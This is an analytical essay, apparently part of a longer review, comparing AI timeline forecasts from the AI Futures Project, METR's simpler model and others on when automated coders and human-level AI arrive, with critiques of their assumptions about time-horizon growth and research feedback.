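In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timelines forecast. One of his main targets was the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave this assumption a probability of 40% to 45%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one nanosecond or 15 minutes.

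Lifland and Jurkovic added the speed-ups from AI help with AI research on top of this acceleration, which does not depend on them. titotal objected to the speed-ups as well. He thought the model's structure was questionable and that hardly anyone had checked it against data.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for the mistakes he had found, though at first they had no time to examine his section on the speed-ups closely. In a fuller reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they rejected most of his criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model "bad". They argue that the horizon's growth will accelerate because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. That may be right, but it isn't a reason to expect an infinite horizon within four years. Lifland's May revision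 had already made the acceleration more likely at long horizons than at short ones.

The forecasters later came closer to titotal's view of the speed-ups. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Changes to other estimates, mostly about time horizons, made up the rest. The forecasters say these improvements to the model changed their views more than any new evidence about AI did.

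The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. He adjusted this output too, moving the median to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

### The 2026 updates

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and both now put the current doubling time at about four months, down from five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would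 need from three years to one.

By August, the AI Futures Project was no longer satisfied with time horizons as the basis for the model, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up their programmers. A simple version of the second has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to programmers being 20 times as fast. The speedup minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

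The predicted date depends little on today's speed-up. If AI makes programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date moves to the spring of 2030. The date depends much more on the doubling time, for which the evidence is poor. That evidence comes largely from Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, who reported that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at first and 4 times as fast seven months later.

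Forecasts based on horizons, revenue and speed-ups produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version before he chose his. Overall, their dates moved slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for this update, thought his version of the model was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

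In the August update, the forecasters also specified that their dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they hadn't made clear whether the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI progress down.

### From an automated coder to human-level AI

An automated coder can write and run any experiment, but people may still have to decide which ones are worth running. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste", and AI acquires it in the second stage of the project's model. That stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The third stage leads to "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is slightly stricter than most people's definition of human-level AI. The forecasters warn that their conversion from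 research ability to general ability is very rough.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were about two years apart on the automated coder but more than four years apart on this last milestone, human-level AI. In January 2026, Lifland's median for it was the start of 2035. The April update moved that about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2033, three years after his date for the automated coder. When the August update came out, Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away, so no later than early 2029.

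Much of this comes from how fast they expect research taste to improve. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it was the biggest source of disagreement about what happens after coding is automated. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra computing power. With Lifland's median settings in December, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of his simulations the doublings got faster.

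In August he raised his estimate of how fast taste improves, because of an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 judged research ideas as well as human experts did, though only on tasks with checkable answers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had failed because of poor judgement on open questions, so the result may not apply to the rest of research.

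*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* analyzes the period after AI has taken over all AI research, using estimates of r, the ratio of λ to β in Ord's version of the growth equation. Progress accelerates by itself when r is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before.

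These estimates are shaky. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1. The average λ is also suspiciously high, because it means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. If extra researchers neither helped nor hindered one another, λ would be 1, and with the same β there would be no acceleration. Growth in computing power over the same period may also have made research effort look more productive than it was. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low.

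The calculation starts only once AI has automated all AI research, so it doesn't give a date for human-level AI. The paper comes closest to a date when it extends METR's recent trend, which suggests that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months.

### A simpler model with the feedback switched off

Thomas Kwa built a model with eight parameters because he found the AI Futures Project's version, with 33, hard to understand and too sensitive to one uncertain assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes it. Software efficiency S grows according to

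dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of them has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. As effective compute, C × S, increases, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

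Kwa assumed that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. His median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032. He doesn't put much weight on the exact year, since he spent only about 15 hours on the project and most of the inputs are educated guesses. Slower automation or faster diminishing returns would delay the median date most, but he found that it would move past 2036 only if both occurred.

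Kwa doesn't report what happens without the feedback, but we can calculate it from his equations. The dates below use the middle of each parameter's range. In the last column, AI's contribution to research labour stays at its January 2026 level.

| Computing power and human staff | 99% automation if AI help keeps growing | 99% automation if AI help stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Grow as Kwa assumes | Early 2033 | Late 2033 |
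| Stop growing in 2029 | About 2108 | About 2198 |

In the first row, the feedback saves less than a year. Labour counts for much less than computing power in Kwa's model, so even a hundredfold increase in effective staff makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. Most of the progress up to 99% automation comes from computing power, which he expects to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

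In the second row, the feedback shortens the forecast by about 90 years, but AI is still short of 99% automation in 2100. These dates are only illustrative, since the equations are not meant to run for a century and a complete stop in 2029 is unlikely. They show again that AI help shortens slow forecasts the most, though not necessarily by enough to bring them before 2100.

Kwa's model probably understates the feedback, because in it AI never automates the last tasks and never develops better taste than people. The model also stops well short of human-level AI.

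### Direct judgements of acceleration

Other people have estimated the acceleration without a model. In METR's pilot survey, the median probability given to a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups were much more cautious than Kokotajlo.

Under the multipliers in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, a superhuman coder would make overall progress about three to five times as fast, even if it sped up only the half that comes from better algorithms. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such a system will exist by 2029 should therefore put the chance of a threefold acceleration by then at close to 50%. But the people surveyed answered before most of 2026's progress in using AI to do AI research.

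Jack Clark of Anthropic is at the other extreme. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, he put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. This would be unaided self-improvement, at least for one generation, though the AI might still be below human level at other work. Unlike outsiders, Clark can see how Anthropic uses its models, but he also has an interest in people believing that those models are powerful.

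Toby Ord, by contrast, expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Most of the models already include a slowdown, but it starts later. In Kwa's model, growth in computing power and staff slows in 2029. If the same slowdown came at the start of 2027, his equations would reach 99% automation in early 2034, about a year later than they do with the 2029 slowdown. So a moderate slowdown is compatible with fairly early dates, and a forecaster needs something closer to a halt to justify late ones.

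The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback is several times too weak for an intelligence explosion. Even if he is right, that may not much change when AI reaches human level, because in Kwa's model AI automates nearly all AI research in the early 2030s even though software growth never becomes explosive.

### What separates early forecasts from late ones

In the AI Futures Project's original version of the model, the shape of the time-horizon trend affects the forecast more than almost anything else. METR reports that changing only the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing his accelerating trend with a plain exponential delayed his own forecast by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every four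 months, as it had recently, the date became 2030. Forecasters who agree about self-improvement could still disagree in these ways about how to extend the trend.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also differ partly on intuition, and neither claims to have an argument that should settle the disagreement. According to the AI Futures Project, recent progress in coding agents makes Kokotajlo feel that an automated coder will arrive in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

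Forecasters disagree more deeply about what happens if current methods lack something important. Kokotajlo takes seriously two such limitations: models don't keep learning after their release, and they need far more data than people do. He told readers of the AI Futures Project that AI might automate most AI research without overcoming either limitation, and that the faster research would then overcome both soon afterwards. This is the clearest form of the self-improvement route, since the AI would help remove its own known defects. Lambert instead expects AI to refine known methods but not supply the new ideas. If he is right, models that extrapolate from coding to everything else give dates for human-level AI that are much too early, even if they predict the automated coder well.

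The last difference between the forecasts is whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's August dates don't, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training by the end of that month. Halstead's 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035 therefore assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the overall probability is lower. If there is a one-in-five chance that a slowdown delays the automated coder past that date, the probability falls to 64%.
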